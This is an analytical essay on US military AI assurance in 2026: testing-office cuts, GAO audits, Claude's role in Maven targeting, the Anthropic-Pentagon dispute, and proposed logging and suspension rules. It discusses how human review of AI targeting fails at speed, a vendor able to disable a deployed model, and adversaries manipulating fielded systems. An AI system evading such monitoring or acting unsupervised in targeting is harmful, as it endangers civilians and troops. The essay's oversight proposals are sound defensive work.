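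Thirty days can be long enough to measure a model's accuracy. Ten analysts who each check 100 answers a day would cover 20,000 in 20 working days. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, that is enough to estimate its error rate to within half a percentage point. But a month is too short to see how people's checking changes once they get used to the model, or how an enemy responds to it.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders faster adoption of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. One of its four "pillars" is assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum gave officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI, and called for an AI test range if Congress funds it. It also gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, and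 ordered annual reviews after that.

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs funding to it. Kane spent nine years advising Congress and the Pentagon, and Chaudhry works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety. Their criticism is slightly too strong, since the memorandum assigns the standard test methods to named officials, including the director of the National Security Agency. But it does not specify who must test each new model before a unit relies on it. Kane and Chaudhry also write that the memorandum sets a one-month deadline for new models, but it only directs agencies to update their buying procedures within 120 days so that they can take on new models quickly.

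### Cuts to the independent testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals such as rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. Its staff check whether the armed services have tested their weapons realistically, and report to the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its workforce and drop any work the law didn't require.

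GAO reported on the results in June 2026, and the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites its figures in a letter to Hegseth. The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of weapons programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173. This raised the number of programmes per authorised civilian post from about two to nearly six.

The office lost fewer people than posts because only 106 of the 126 posts had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Breaking Defense also says the list had 173 programmes before the office removed 90. Warren's version is more likely to be right, because GAO itself describes a reduced staff overseeing 173 programmes, and a fall from 265 to 173 matches a removal of about 90. Some of the removed programmes had been cancelled or merged,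 so they no longer needed separate oversight. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract, and they had too few secure rooms for classified work. They said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Their view is credible because they do the assessments, but it is a judgement of the risk, not a count of faulty weapons. Such a count would be hard to produce because an office with fewer experts will find fewer faults.

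They were also concerned that the armed services could avoid some operational tests by using the "middle tier", a faster acquisition route. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's oversight list. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons whichever route a service uses, but there may be no independent check that the tests took place or were hard enough.

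In his order, Hegseth described the work he was cutting as redundant and non-essential. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year and help the Pentagon field weapons faster. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in August that the Pentagon had produced no analysis to support the decision. GAO found that the office was studying its own workload in response to an inquiry from Congress.

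According to Warren's letter, the testing office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the removal at the end of August. Federal law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version whenever it restricts a report. The removed reports were already unclassified, so protecting secrets is a weak justification for removing them. After an accident with a weapon in service, investigators can use old test results to find out whether testers had already seen the fault.

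### The October audit of responsible AI

Software such as a general-purpose language model may never reach the weapons testers. The Pentagon gives its chief digital and AI officer the main responsibility for what it calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how well this was working. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February.

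At that time, the division in charge of Responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 authorised positions. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) also reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The council where officials are supposed to settle problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. That guidance may have been more urgent, but the meetings would have let parts of the department compare problems.

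GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, and four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's principles for Responsible AI. Ten selected cases can't show how common these gaps are among all 378. But if the people responsible for a system don't know whether anyone is monitoring it, they are unlikely to have a reliable count of its failures.

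The January strategy also changed what Responsible AI means. GAO says it now involves using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. A model can meet this condition without meeting any of the older principles, which concerned how a system performs, such as whether it is reliable within defined uses and whether people can switch it off.

### Maven in the war with Iran

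Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in images and video and point analysts to unusual activity. During Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir, to generate and prioritise targets. Kane and Chaudhry give several figures for its speed:

| Figure | Where Kane and Chaudhry say it comes from | Average pace |
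|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | No origin named | One every 86 seconds |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | Pentagon data | One every 4 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in a single day | The Maven programme | One every 17 seconds |
| Goal of 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour | Intelligence officials | One every 3.6 seconds |

The strike total covers the whole campaign, so it does not show how many strikes began with a Maven recommendation. None of the figures measures whether the targets were correct.

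Critics worry that people can't properly review targets at this pace. Whether they can depends on the number of reviewers. If each review takes one person five minutes, four people working at any one time could handle 1,000 targets a day. Reviewing 5,000 a day would take about 17 people at a time, and 1,000 an hour about 83. The military could settle much of this argument by publishing how long its staff spent on each target and how many they rejected.

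The accuracy figures are from 2024, before the war. According to Kane and Chaudhry, evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry do not give the number of images, the conditions, or how many of the mistakes were dangerous, such as identifying a bus as a tank.

The 40% error rate from 2024 can't be used to estimate how many strikes on Iran hit the wrong target. The software has probably changed since then, Claude's job of generating and prioritising targets is different from recognising objects in an image, and people were supposed to check each target before a strike. Those checks may not have raised accuracy to the analysts' 84%, because analysts who trust the system too much may miss mistakes they would have caught on their own. The military needs to measure the accuracy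 of analysts and software working together and compare it with that of analysts working alone.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. The programme is classified, so outsiders can't confirm this. If they are right, 38 days of heavy use have produced almost no safety record.

Even accurate identification would not prevent every mistaken strike. A US strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific AI error. Software can correctly recognise a building while its users have the wrong information about who is inside, and it would still pass a test that scores only object recognition.

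An estimated error rate is also little use if nobody acts on it. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that it was wrong about 10% of the time, which would be about 3,700 people, yet reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

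### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In response, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 1 May it increased the number of frontier AI vendors allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

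The surveillance limit is mainly about civil liberties, but the limit on autonomous weapons can be judged as a claim about reliability. A developer that excludes a use sets the operating conditions for its product, much as an aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum speed. A system can also fail too often in a use that is lawful. A record of Claude helping analysts would not show how it performs when nobody checks its choices, because the analysts' corrections are part of that record.

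The government's argument is also partly about reliability. The June memorandum requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. However accurate a model is, it is unreliable for the people using it if its vendor can switch it off during a battle. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with limited exceptions. It presents the military chain of command, not the vendor, as the source of accountability for how the armed forces use AI.

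Both concerns are reasonable, and an "any lawful use" contract doesn't settle the first. An autonomous weapon based on Claude would still need the tests and, unless exempt, the senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires. But if vendors can't restrict risky uses, the government has to find the limits of their models itself. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the January strategy, likewise argues that the contract language shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. Kane and Chaudhry accept that private companies should not make core military policy. They add that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge of proper use, which seems right. A failure rate for unsupervised target selection, measured by testers independent of both sides, would do more to resolve the disagreement than either side's assurances.

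### The case for speed and the replies to it

Pentagon leaders argue that slow adoption is dangerous. "Speed defines victory in the AI era", Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a statement quoted by ExecutiveGov. Hegseth said that barriers to AI, including testing and evaluation, are "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. If a new tool would find enemy missile launchers sooner or recognize civilians better than tired analysts do, each month of delay could lead to avoidable deaths. Forces also learn things from using a system that they would never learn in a laboratory.

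Some existing delays are hard to defend. Kane and Chaudhry report that security approval for software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, so a model may be obsolete by the time officials approve it. They support quick, provisional security approvals with continuous monitoring, and say that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago.

They would not relax the separate check of whether a model does its job, because a secure model can still be wrong about targets. They also argue that operators bypass systems they don't trust, so a force that skips evaluation may not gain speed. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI".

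Senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that an enemy could deliberately cause a hastily fielded weapon to kill allied troops or civilians, in the hope that the host country would restrict American use of its bases or airspace.

Fielding AI speeds up learning only if somebody records the outcomes. A force learns little from thousands of uses if it doesn't know which recommendations were right, which version of the system made them and what the operators did. The January strategy calls for measuring AI's effect on missions as well as deployment speed, which allows for this kind of record-keeping. But the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry. It also missed legal deadlines to set up a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an AI governance committee.

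### Writing the record into law

A US Senate committee has proposed that Congress, rather than the Pentagon, set the basic duties. Its draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review process into law, making it harder to waive. The bill would also require systems to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. Such a repository could also supply the reports that allies would need to share.

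The draft is more useful than the current directive for building a track record because it would require evidence about individual decisions. An investigator who has the data behind a mistaken target can tell whether the software misread an image or relied on an old database. The draft would also make the testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work against adaptive enemies, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it without enough people to do the testing.

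The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to do. A launch ban makes sense for lack of evidence alone, since no armed force can build a safety record for AI by letting it make real nuclear launch decisions.

### Building a record before critical use

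An armed force that wants to use AI for targeting can collect a good deal of evidence before lives depend on the software. It could begin with a silent trial, in which the software and human analysts examine the same images but the analysts never see the software's answers. Suppose they examine 5,000 images and disagree on 600, and reviewers find that the analysts were right about 350 of those and the software about 250. The analysts are then more accurate by 100 images, or two percentage points, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. The reviewers should also check a random sample of the images on which both agreed, because people and software can make the same mistake.

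Staff also need experience working with the software's answers, which they can gain on tasks where errors are easy to reverse. According to Fortune (2026), Michael told an audience that AI can draft an annual report to Congress in 5 hours instead of 200. An official can check such a draft before anyone relies on it, but how well the software writes reports is weak evidence of how well it recognises targets. The software could instead sort images for analysts who must still examine every one, which is closer to recognising targets.

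Supervisors should plant known errors during this stage and count how many the staff catch. Suppose the software makes a severe error in one recommendation in 1,000, and staff catch 85% of such errors. They would then miss a severe error in about one recommendation in 6,700, or roughly one a week at 1,000 recommendations a day. Supervisors should repeat the exercise at the speed a war would require, as Kane and Chaudhry suggest, because people who catch 85% of errors when they have five minutes may catch far fewer in 20 seconds.

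From the first trial onwards, the force should log every recommendation, the software version, the data it used, how long a person spent reviewing it and whether they accepted it. The log should include rejected recommendations because the near misses are among them. Investigators should find out whether each recommendation in a random sample was correct. They should record "unknown" as a separate result, because counting unknown cases as successes would make the system look safer the less anyone investigated it.

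Each update calls for new tests. The force could keep a set of test cases that the vendor never sees and use it to compare the old and new versions. This is compatible with the 30-day target, because a new model could reach the classified network within a month and start with silent trials and low-consequence work, while targeting staff kept the older version until the new one had passed. The vendor would have to agree to keep supporting the older version.

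Commanders also need to decide in advance what would make them suspend the system, because in the middle of a campaign they will be under pressure to explain a failure away. Suppose they expect 5 severe errors in every 10,000 recommendations and agree to suspend the system if they find 10. If the error rate stayed as expected, chance alone would trigger a suspension about 3% of the time. If the rate doubled, they would reach 10 only 54% of the time, so a count like this is too slow to be the only safeguard. A single attack on a protected site because of a false identification should be enough to suspend that use of the system until investigators understand the cause. Someone outside the programme should have the authority to order the suspension.

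A military can withdraw an AI system only if people can still do the work without it. Analysts would need regular practice at finding targets unaided, and the force would need enough analysts to cover the most important tasks. When the need is urgent, commanders may use a system before it has gone through all these stages. They can still keep the logs, since recording a recommendation does not delay the decision.
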